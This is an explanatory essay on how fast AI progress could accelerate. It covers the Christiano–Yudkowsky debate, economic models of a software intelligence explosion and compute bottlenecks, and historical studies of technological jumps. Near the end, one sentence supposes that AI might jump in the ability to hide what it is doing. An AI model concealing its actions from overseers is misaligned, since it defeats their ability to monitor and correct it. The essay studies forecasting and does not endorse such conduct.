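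Christiano accepts that AlphaGo and its successors were impressive, and estimates that AlphaZero was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend in Go. He attributes this to how little anyone had spent on Go before DeepMind arrived. In a field with hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, researchers have already found the easy improvements, and a newcomer can't get far ahead by hiring one good team. New ideas usually start worse than the existing technology and attract money as they improve.

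How crowded a field looks depends on where its boundaries are drawn. In 1903, few people were working on powered flight, but many were working on transport. Heavy spending on AI makes people less likely to overlook an improvement to the methods everyone already uses. It does less to prevent a surprise from a different method that only a few people take seriously. Even then, Christiano would be badly wrong only if those few developed the method without attracting imitators.

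### The 2021 exchange

Christiano wanted to settle the dispute with forecasts. He offered to bet on almost anything, including test scores, wages, the sizes of industries and the economic value of language models. Yudkowsky agreed to look for bets but found few that he wanted to make. He said he didn't think he knew much about the years before the jump.

This follows from his view that a threshold lies somewhere ahead but nobody knows where. On that view, the sensible forecast for next year is still that existing trends will continue. He expected some trends to jump upwards, but he could not have said in 2015 that Go would be one of them, so he would have had to bet on a large collection of trends. His confident predictions were about what happens after AI passes the threshold, when there may be nobody alive to collect on a bet.

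Christiano did not think this proved Yudkowsky wrong, but he objected to Yudkowsky's claim that people like Christiano kept being surprised by events such as AlphaGo. He argued that if the two views led to the same forecasts, neither could have the better record. He also found it odd that a deep truth about AI should show up only at the end and never in a smaller surprise along the way.

Suppose, for illustration, that Christiano's view implies an 80 per cent chance of steady progress on some test, and Yudkowsky's implies 50 per cent. Each steady result then favours Christiano's view by 1.6 to 1, and five independent ones favour it by about 10 to 1. If Yudkowsky's view also implies 80 per cent, no number of steady results changes the odds, but an occasional surprise can't add much support for his view either.

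Yudkowsky replied that "trend lines permit anything", because after the event someone can always find a curve that leads to what happened. He and Christiano discussed the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 extrapolated the falling price of computing. On his curve, a $10 million supercomputer would match the computing power of a human brain before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would match it by 2030. Yudkowsky remembered this as a failed forecast of human-level AI around 2010. Christiano read it as a forecast for 2030 or later, which still looked reasonable. The curve predicted the price of computing well, but it gave no way to tell whether human-level AI would arrive with the supercomputer or the personal computer, or when anyone would have the right software.

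But hindsight can't explain every smooth trend. When Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen the measure of progress in Go to make AlphaGo look predictable, Christiano answered that the graph was from 2014, before AlphaGo existed.

Yudkowsky and Christiano did find a few signs that would favor one view over the other. Yudkowsky said that a single project to build general AI costing more than $50 billion would be weak evidence for Christiano's view, and that spending near $10 trillion would be perhaps twenty times as likely on Christiano's view as on his own. Christiano said he would take Yudkowsky's view more seriously if AI looked very capable but added little economic value, or if one new method improved performance on a valuable task as much as making the model ten times larger would.

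Yudkowsky also predicted that language models would need a major design change before they gained the real understanding that GPT-3 lacked. Christiano expected larger models with modest changes to be enough. Even this disagreement was hard to test. When Christiano listed possible changes, Yudkowsky classed several as major, and Christiano pointed out that by this standard major changes were already happening more than once a year. They later agreed on one bet, about AI in a mathematics competition.

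## The case that speed can be estimated from a feedback loop

Some researchers think people can estimate in advance how fast an AI would improve itself, though Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could even measure it. Human researchers already improve AI software, and there are records, though poor ones, of how much work this took. Those records should help show whether progress would speed up or slow down if AI later did the same work.

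Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this case in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025). They suppose that AI has taken over all the work of AI research and development (R&D) while the stock of computing hardware stays fixed. If progress kept speeding up under these conditions, the result would be a software intelligence explosion, driven by better software alone. Software includes training methods, data and the programs built around a model. Eth and Davidson expect hardware to keep improving, but they leave that out to see whether better software would be enough to keep progress speeding up.

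### Harder papers and more researchers

In their simplest illustration, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and each paper makes AI software more efficient. After two papers, efficiency has doubled, so the same computers can run two AI researchers. The next doubling is harder. If it takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If each doubling keeps needing 1.5 times as many papers as the previous one, with twice as many researchers to write them, it takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and all the doublings together take eight months.

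Now suppose that the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18. The doublings then take two, three and four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps growing. Because the workforce doubles each time, progress speeds up only if each doubling takes fewer than twice as many papers as the last.

The same idea has a standard form in the economics of innovation. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *E* the amount of research labour. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write the growth of *A* as

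d*A*/d*t* = *c* · *E*^λ · *A*^(1 − β),

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers add. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate, *c* · *E*^λ · *A*^(−β). If β is positive and the number of researchers stays the same, this rate falls as software improves.

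While people do the research, *E* depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it on fixed hardware, *E* rises in proportion to *A*, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β), so it rises over time if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, the returns to research:

*r* = λ/β.

It is the number of doublings of software efficiency that people get from each doubling of cumulative research input. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, stays exponential at exactly 1 and slows down below 1. (Some papers use the letter *r* for 1 + λ − β, which is the exponent of *A* in the combined equation. The dividing line is still 1, but other values differ. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, *r* is 2 by the first definition and 1.5 by the second.)

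Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If λ = 1, each later doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Months to 32 times the efficiency | Months to about 1,000 times | Months for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 43.7 | 147.7 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 24.1 | 37.7 | 55.0 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 16.9 | 19.9 | 20.5 |

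The last column can't be literally true, because it implies infinite efficiency after 55 or about 20 months. Software must eventually approach some physical limit, and *r* then falls towards zero. Nobody knows how far away the limit is. The middle columns are more useful. A thousandfold improvement takes less than two years if *r* is 2, about three years if it is 1.2, and more than twelve years if it is 0.8.

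The ratio alone doesn't determine the pace. If *r* is 1.2 but λ is 0.5 instead of 1, all the doublings together take about 107 months rather than 55. Progress can also be fast for a while even when *r* is below 1. In an example from Forethought's March report, *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

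### Estimates from past progress

Eth and Davidson's argument depends on *r* being roughly the same whether people or machines do the research. If it is, *r* can be estimated simply now. The growth rate of *A* stays constant only if λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. In a period of steady growth, *r* is therefore the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research labour.

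One study of algorithms in general, for example, found a median efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year on problems with large datasets. American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 per cent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of about 4, an estimate that Eth and Davidson themselves treat with great caution.

The research group Epoch AI has made most of the estimates for particular fields. Its earlier work, including a 2024 survey of ways to estimate how research effort turns into ideas, covered computer vision, chess programs and several other kinds of software. In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch, made new estimates for three areas of AI, using publications to measure research effort. The table combines figures from this work as reported by Eth and Davidson, by Chan and colleagues, and by Tadepalli (2026) in *Efficiency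 vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – |
| Computer vision, earlier estimate | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning, earlier estimate | 1.6 | – |
| Reinforcement learning, Ho and Whitfill | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 |
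| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers | 3.5 | – |

(The chess interval covers 95 per cent of the estimated probability and the others 90 per cent. Linear programming and satisfiability solvers are general methods for optimisation and logic problems, and are less relevant to modern AI.)

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the intervals include values on both sides of it. The exceptions are language models, the most relevant field, which favour acceleration, and chess, which has a central estimate below 1 and counts against it. Chess has unusually good data, because ratings record how strong the programs were each year. For the three areas of AI, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of progress and had to assume it was constant.

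Their measure of effort is also incomplete. Language models use residual connections, a technique that came largely from computer vision, so a count of language researchers misses some of the relevant work. If the missing work grew more slowly than the counted work, the true *r* is higher than the estimate.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a different measure of research effort, based on staff and computing power at OpenAI from 2022. They estimate that software efficiency grew about threefold a year and research inputs slightly more than threefold, which puts *r* at about 0.96. This measure leaves out the outside research that OpenAI drew on. For language models, switching between two reasonable measures of effort moves the central estimate from nearly 2 to just under 1.

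Eth and Davidson first adjust the historical figures upwards. Most estimates cover only the efficiency of a model's main training, and including later improvements such as fine-tuning might raise *r* by a factor of up to two. Counting the entirely new abilities that software progress produces might raise it by another factor of two. This gives a range of 1 to 4, which they then lower to about 0.5 to 2 because the historical gains came while computing power was growing quickly and their scenario holds it fixed. These adjustments are judgements, and each is large enough to move *r* across the dividing line.

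Chan and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes Eth and Davidson, calculate what the historical estimates would imply if nothing else slowed progress. They average Ho and Whitfill's results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, software progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months, when a year of progress at the original pace would take about five weeks.

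A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill consider such values unrealistic, but hope the data are good enough to estimate the ratio of the exponents, even if not each exponent separately. If λ were 1 and the ratio stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17. The equation also comes from economies in which research effort grew by a few per cent a year, so applying it to an explosion means extrapolating far beyond that range. The philosopher Toby Ord also objects that such local estimates are not enough to determine the outcome.

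### The August 2025 forecast

Davidson and Tom Houlden turned the model into a forecast in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They simulate software progress from the point when a company has AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This raises research labour 900-fold at once. The simulation assumes fixed computing power and no deliberate pauses.

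The result depends on three uncertain quantities. The first is how much faster software progress becomes when the company starts using this AI. Davidson and Houlden use 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, based partly on a survey of five AI researchers whose estimates for AI progress as a whole ran from 2 to 20 times. The second is *r*, for which they use 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The third is how much software can improve before it reaches its limits. They guess that it can improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten, and they lower *r* with each doubling so that *r* reaches zero at the limit.

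Running the model many times with values drawn from these ranges gave the following forecast. A "year of progress" is the total AI progress that software and computing power together produce in a year at recent rates.

| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Davidson and Houlden assume that software supplied half of recent progress, so matching three years of total progress through software alone would take six years' worth of software progress. At the median initial speed-up of 8, a company would make that much progress within a year even if progress never accelerated again. The 60 per cent forecast therefore depends at least as much on the initial speed-up as on *r*. The chance of ten years of progress in one year depends more on *r* staying high and the limits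 being far away.

They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers. They conclude more broadly that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as before and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a new approach to AI. That pace is slower than the days or weeks that Bostrom found plausible for the step to superintelligence. It would still leave little time to respond, because AI would already match top human experts at AI research when the year began.

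The forecast is also conditional. It estimates what would follow full automation, and gives no date for that and no chance of it happening.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

AI researchers test most of their ideas by running experiments, which need computing power. If hardware is fixed and the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold, each one has a thousandth as much compute. The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that this shortage would stop the loop, whatever *r* had been in the past.

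The shortage would be less serious the more labour can replace experiments, for example by designing them better or choosing more carefully which to run. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. If it is above 1, enough researchers can make up for almost any shortage. At exactly 1, extra researchers always help, but doubling their number helps less than doubling both researchers and compute.

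Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how each company's mix of compute and staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If compute and staff were poor substitutes, companies should have spent a shrinking share of their research budgets on compute as its price fell. They didn't, and σ came out at about 2.6 in the first model. At that value, an explosion is possible if *r* is above 1.

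The second model replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models were growing quickly, so each experiment became more expensive even as compute got cheaper. Companies responded by spending a larger share of their budgets on compute, as they would if staff could not replace large experiments. The estimate of σ from this model is about −0.1. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the margin of error easily includes 0. If σ is near 0, the loop would fizzle out unless each improvement in software made the next one easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu think implausible.

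More efficient software doesn't remove the bottleneck in the second model. It reduces the compute each experiment needs, but it also makes the largest training runs more productive to the same degree, so an experiment has to be correspondingly more ambitious to be informative about those runs.

Whitfill and Wu prefer the second model, but it changed their views only moderately. They had data on four companies, much of it guesswork, and they assumed that research compute was always the same multiple of training compute, using a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Chan and colleagues also describe the evidence as mixed, and think the answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

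Ho and Whitfill also calculated the intermediate case, where σ is 1. The effective value of *r* is then the original value multiplied by labour's share in producing research. OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, and after some adjustments Ho and Whitfill put compute's share at about two-thirds. With compute fixed, only labour's third can grow, so *r* falls threefold, from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision. Progress accelerates only if the original *r* was above 3.

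Davidson and Houlden also assume that σ is 1 and correct for compute, but their median *r* is 1.2. They make a further upward adjustment because AI researchers would become more intelligent as well as more numerous, and a few brilliant researchers may achieve things that any number of mediocre ones could not. The disagreement is largely about how much research a given gain in intelligence is worth, and there is very little data on that.

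People who doubt the bottleneck have other replies. Forethought's March report points out that researchers can already learn a lot from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models that had used less than a thousandth as much compute. A huge AI workforce could also find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it once the result is clear, and switch to methods that need little compute, such as better prompts.

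The history of AI research is also good evidence against a strict bottleneck in raw compute. By one estimate, the compute available for AI experiments grew about a hundred-million-fold in the 13 years after 2012, while research labour grew perhaps a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold. If labour and compute were poor substitutes, the scarcer one should have nearly halted progress at some point, but this never happened. This history is weaker evidence against Whitfill and Wu's second model, because the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run changed much less.

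Davidson and Houlden also suggest imagining an AI company with 30 times fewer researchers, each thinking 30 times more slowly. Most people would expect it to make much slower progress with the same computers. If labour matters that much below the present level, it would be a strange coincidence for additional labour to stop mattering just above that level. Someone who thinks compute is the bottleneck could reply that researchers at AI companies already say they are short of compute, whereas the slow researchers would hardly have time to use the compute they had.

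Given these replies, fixed hardware probably would not prevent all speed-up. They are weaker evidence that returns would stay above 1 for many doublings, which an explosion requires.

Training time is a separate constraint. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and if every new generation needed that long, the loop could not run faster than that, however many researchers it had. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, developers could train in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model. Eth and Davidson therefore expect this bottleneck to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much such methods can shorten training.

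### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have got most of what they can from historical statistics, and propose experiments instead.

One kind of experiment would measure how much software progress comes from better data. Researchers could combine older training methods with newer data, or the reverse, and see which change accounts for the gain. Past studies had to infer this from published models in which both had changed at once. If most of the gain came from data, Ho and Whitfill would think an explosion less likely, although AI might also become good at producing and filtering data.

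A second kind of experiment would test the compute bottleneck directly by randomly assigning researchers computing budgets of different sizes and comparing how much they improve the software. Random assignment matters because well-funded laboratories also tend to attract the best researchers, so comparing existing laboratories can't separate the effects of talent and compute. A third kind would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in larger ones. If they usually did, a fixed stock of hardware would be much less of an obstacle.

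All this would be expensive, because testing whether a method works at the largest scale requires a training run of that size, which few organisations can afford. Human researchers with small budgets might also find fewer ways around the shortage than a million AI researchers would.

The closest thing to a result concerns the third proposal. Tadepalli reports that Gundlach and colleagues retrained older language model designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the differences to the largest scale. Their results account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit grows with the amount of compute contributed a factor of about 2,700, and changes that help equally at every scale contributed the remaining factor of only about 2.6.

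This supports the suspicion that much of the apparent progress in software came from growing hardware. If so, historical estimates of *r* are too high for a world with fixed hardware. But the result doesn't show how many further improvements researchers could find at today's scale, and it rests on extrapolation rather than full-size training runs. Neither Tadepalli nor Chan and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned compute budgets, and in 2026 Chan and colleagues were still asking for more data on the question.

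### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

In the basic model, doubling the number of AI researchers has the same effect as making them twice as good. Karthik Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His 2026 model separates progress in efficiency, which is how much work AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already do, from progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

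In his model, efficiency and capability must both improve quickly enough for an explosion, because whichever improves too slowly eventually limits progress. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks with very little compute, but the project still can't finish until people do the rest. If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks with the same limited compute, which leaves less for each task.

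Each kind of progress has its own version of *r*, and both must be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency (0.92 a year in his central estimate) by that of research labour (0.86 a year), which gives 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Unlike the earlier estimates, his relies mainly on the cost of running models rather than training them, because that determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of computers can support.

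Nobody outside the companies has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability indirectly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures task length by how long a skilled person takes, and finds the length at which a model succeeds on half its attempts. This length had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Using the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI do about 60 per cent of the work that had still needed people. He attributes 46 per cent of the growth in task length to software and the rest to more compute. The resulting value for capability is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

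He then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the ranges for his inputs. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. In 37 per cent only the capability condition held, in 7 per cent only the efficiency condition did, and in 7 per cent neither did. Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. Efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80 per cent of the draws, which is a more robust result.

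The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so even cases that pass both tests could still run into the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu describe. Some tasks always remain for people in the model, so it is a poor guide to what would happen after full automation. But it may also miss one way an explosion could happen, because it represents an AI with better research judgement than any human only as a gain in efficiency.

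Tadepalli's main practical finding is that the growth rate of efficiency is the most useful input to measure. Knowing it exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty over whether both conditions hold, compared with only 24 per cent for all his other inputs together. Existing estimates of that rate differ by more than a factor of ten. One, based on the falling price of running models, is that efficiency improves by a factor of 3.2 each year. Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements that don't depend on scale raised efficiency by a factor of only 2.6 in eleven years.

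## How often technologies have jumped ahead of their trend

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about jumps mostly by citing examples, such as the Wright brothers' aeroplane and AlphaGo. Such examples don't show how common jumps are, because people remember the striking ones. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020) is the most detailed attempt to count jumps. Katja Grace, Daniel Kokotajlo and their colleagues wanted to know how often technologies in general jump, to get a starting estimate for AI that they could adjust for anything special about it.

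### Measuring a jump in years

For each new record, the researchers divided the improvement over the previous record by the earlier rate of progress, then subtracted the years between the two records. They called a result of at least ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred years large.

Superconductors make a simple example. These materials carry electricity with no resistance, but only below a certain temperature, and since 1911 physicists have looked for ones that work at higher temperatures. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the record rises by an average of 0.41 kelvin (K) a year until 1986. AI Impacts lists a material that worked at 35 K in that year and another, a compound of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen, that worked at 93 K in 1987. The size of the jump is

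(93 − 35) / 0.41 − 1 ≈ 140 years.

Because of the subtraction, a field that stands still for a century and then makes a century's progress at once has not jumped.

According to AI Impacts (2019), a researcher found the earlier rate by looking at the records so far and deciding whether they fitted a straight line or an exponential curve, and when the current trend had begun. The rate was the average rate of progress between the first and last records of that trend. After the 1987 discovery, the superconductor record rose by 5.7 K a year. At that rate, the same jump would equal only about nine years of progress, too few to count, but nobody in 1986 could have known the new rate.

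A researcher also judged whether each jump was robust, meaning that it clearly departed from a well-established trend. If the earlier records are few or erratic, a new record can be a hundred years ahead of the fitted line without being very surprising.

### The ten large jumps

The group collected about ninety suggestions. Some came from questions it posted on Facebook and Quora, some from people who answered its offer of a bounty, and some from an image search for graphs with abrupt bends. About fifty of these were still waiting for a full investigation when the group described its method. The finished cases cover 21 areas and 38 trends. (Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives 37 at the start and 38 in her summary.)

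Most of the data came from existing datasets or from whatever the researchers could find online. When a source gave a range, they used the lowest figure, and when they knew only that progress had happened within some period, they dated it to the end of that period. Grace expects many small errors but would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the robust events.

The researchers found 63 events that put some trend at least ten years ahead. For 48 of them, the earlier trend was too unclear for the jump to mean much. Ten of the other 15 were robust and put the trend more than a century ahead.

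| Event | Date | Measure | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by an artificial object | 227 |
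| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers and of weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| Yttrium barium copper oxide | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

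Another five robust events each put a technology between ten and a hundred years ahead of its trend: the warship HMS *Warrior* (1860), the Eiffel Tower (1889), the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft (1956), pellets that a rocket carried into space (1957) and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper (2009).

Four of the ten large events concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic, so the list is less varied than it looks.

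### Why they happened

Several of the jumps happened when a technology crossed a threshold on some other measure. Early aeroplanes got faster every year, but they couldn't break the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Grace notes that the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record ocean liner in 1909. Had it been able to cross the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. In 1919, after sixteen years of steady improvement in aeroplanes, a converted bomber made the crossing at 106 knots, according to AI Impacts, about four times the liners' record.

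Missile speeds jumped for a similar reason. An unpowered missile can cross the Atlantic only if it starts at about 7,000 knots, so the first one to do so had to be far faster than any aeroplane. Grace points out that people who followed rocket speeds could have predicted this, because they could see rockets improving faster than aeroplanes and could calculate the speed a rocket needed to reach another continent.

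This cause could easily apply to AI, as in the ten-step task, and people who followed the underlying ability while it was still too weak to matter would have the same kind of warning.

Other jumps depended on new physics. Nuclear weapons release energy from the atomic nucleus, whereas earlier explosives used chemical reactions. The superconductors of 1986 and 1987 were ceramics, and physicists had thought the leading theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 K. The closest equivalent in AI, and the one Yudkowsky has in mind, would be a new method that works for reasons few people expected. A forecaster could hardly predict such a method from the earlier trend.

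But new methods don't always produce a jump. AI Impacts found that AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and drew much of the field towards today's methods, was only a few years ahead of the trend in error rates, although that trend was based on just two years of results. The ratings of the best chess programs never jumped ten years ahead of their trend between 1984 and 2018, and a single data point in 2008 that was four years ahead already stands out on the graph. These were the only two AI trends in the study, which Grace says isn't very many.

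A sudden rise in spending probably also contributed to the nuclear case. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 prices, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. A government could also raise AI spending suddenly, but it would gain fewer years than one might expect because AI spending has already been growing so fast. When the largest AI projects cost about $100 million, one forecaster calculated that an American effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project might cost $1 trillion, or 10,000 times as much. At the rate the largest projects were then growing, they would have reached that cost in just under four years anyway. Companies have since raised their spending enormously, so a government now has less room to multiply it.

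The remaining large jumps seem to have happened because few people had wanted the record. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. There was never enough demand to fill it, and it lost money for years before its owners sold it for laying telegraph cable. The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles up, when the previous record was about one mile. It was built to frighten Parisians and was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time but not worth building.

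The statistics fit this explanation. The study's 16 trends for a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. The researchers found no jumps in the three measures closest to overall value, such as the real price of books, though these were also the hardest to measure. Jumps therefore seem rarer on measures that many people are paid to improve, as Christiano would expect. If so, AI is less likely to jump in abilities that companies compete to sell than in abilities that nobody is trying to improve, which might include the ability to hide what it is doing.

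### Other measures and other curves

Whether a technology jumped ahead of its trend, and by how much, often depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead in explosive power for their weight, but they were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect. The first transatlantic telegraph represented more than two thousand years of progress for short messages, but no progress for long ones. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by fast ship, which took about nine days.

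The choice of curve to fit to the earlier data can matter just as much. With the usual straight lines and exponential curves, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships has eleven jumps of more than ten years between 1637 and 1876. With a hyperbola, which rises ever more steeply, it has none, and the *Great Eastern* falls from about 400 years ahead of trend to 11 or 13. The hyperbola fits the earlier data better, but it implies infinitely large ships in the late 1860s. Nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. A forecaster who used the hyperbola would have been less surprised by the *Great Eastern* but badly wrong about the decades after it.

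The size of a jump is also a poor guide to its effect on the world. For most purposes, the second-largest ship of 1858 would have served as well as the largest, and a less powerful gun would have served as well as the most powerful one of 1918. Some of the most famous inventions produced no robust jump. Penicillin made syphilis much less unpleasant to treat, but American deaths from the disease were already falling. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of trend in how much cotton one person could clean in a day, but American cotton production had been growing just as fast before it.

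With printing, the growth rate of book production changed more clearly than its level. The number of books produced in Western Europe had been doubling every 104 years, and it began doubling every 43 years shortly after the printing press was invented. By Grace's rough count, 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterward, and a forecaster who looks only for jumps could miss an acceleration that matters more.

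One critic thinks the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress is nearly useless for judging risk because, as Yudkowsky also complained, someone can always find a smooth curve afterward. The critic would rather ask whether the change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it. The arrival of European ships was sudden for the Aztecs, even if shipbuilding had progressed steadily in Europe.

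### Sempere's survey

AI Impacts describes its rate of jumps as a loose upper bound on the rate for ordinary technologies, because its researchers went looking for jumps. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had also contributed research on ship sizes to AI Impacts, tried to avoid this bias by starting from a list made for another purpose. He took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's collection of histories, including aviation, glass, condoms and roller coasters. He then read about each one, usually in its Wikipedia article, and decided whether it had ever jumped.

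He thought that 19 of the 50 technologies had jumped ahead of their trend, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24 per cent of the technologies, though he had marked one of them, the transistor, as only a possible jump. He guessed that a third of the big jumps would pass AI Impacts' stricter test if someone investigated them thoroughly. That would leave 4 technologies, or 8 per cent, whereas AI Impacts found a large robust jump in 32 per cent of its trends.

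Sempere's list is closer to a random sample, but his judgements are much looser. He had no common unit for the size of a jump, and he admits that someone with his interests might see too many jumps. Critics disputed several of the big ones. Radar improved very quickly during the Second World War, but governments were spending heavily on it, and a believer in gradual progress would expect more effort to bring faster progress. Petroleum use grew rapidly after about 1850, but that could have happened without any jump in how well people could heat or light their homes. The type of transistor Sempere had in mind was at first slower and less reliable than its rival, and when it appeared, the amount of computing a dollar could buy kept growing at almost the same rate.

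Sempere replied that radar's effects were sudden for the Germans, whose submarines became much less effective. This is a reasonable answer to a question about warning, but it uses "jump" in a different sense than AI Impacts did.

A researcher from AI Impacts checked his guess of one third against the eight cases that both AI Impacts and Sempere had studied. Sempere thought seven of them had plausibly had a big jump, and AI Impacts had found large robust jumps in three, or 43 per cent of the seven. That is somewhat higher than a third, but one case more or fewer would change it a lot. The researcher also warned that some of Sempere's categories, such as robotics, contain many separate technologies. A broad field has more chances to jump at least once, so the rate for a single technology should be lower.

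### From technologies to years

AI Impacts found a large robust jump in 32 per cent of its trends, but an average of only 0.001 such jumps per trend per year. The two figures are compatible because many of the trends cover centuries. At a constant 0.1 per cent chance of a jump each year, a trend would need about 385 years to have a 32 per cent chance of at least one.

| Chance per year | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 300 years |
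|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 26% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 95% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | over 99% |

Sempere also arrived at about 0.1 per cent a year. He rounded the share of technologies with a large robust jump to 10 per cent. For those that do jump, he estimated a chance of 1 per cent a year, because his big jumps had taken 88 years on average, counting from 1750 or the technology's start, whichever was later. This average leaves out printing and includes only technologies that had already jumped. Counting from the true beginning of each technology would have raised the average to 1,055 years, so the annual rate depends heavily on the starting date.

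For AI, he raised the estimates to a 30 per cent chance that it ever has a large robust jump and, if it does, a chance of about 2 per cent a year. Together these imply a 5 to 6 per cent chance of a jump within ten years. He says he did not raise the estimates in a principled way, and that more thought might change them substantially.

One of his critics accepted 24 per cent as a reasonable chance that a field has a big jump at some time in its history, but thought a jump just as AI reaches human level was much less likely. A jump decades earlier or later would not produce the sudden takeoff that people worry about. Like Christiano, the critic thought AI researchers had probably found most of the easy improvements already.

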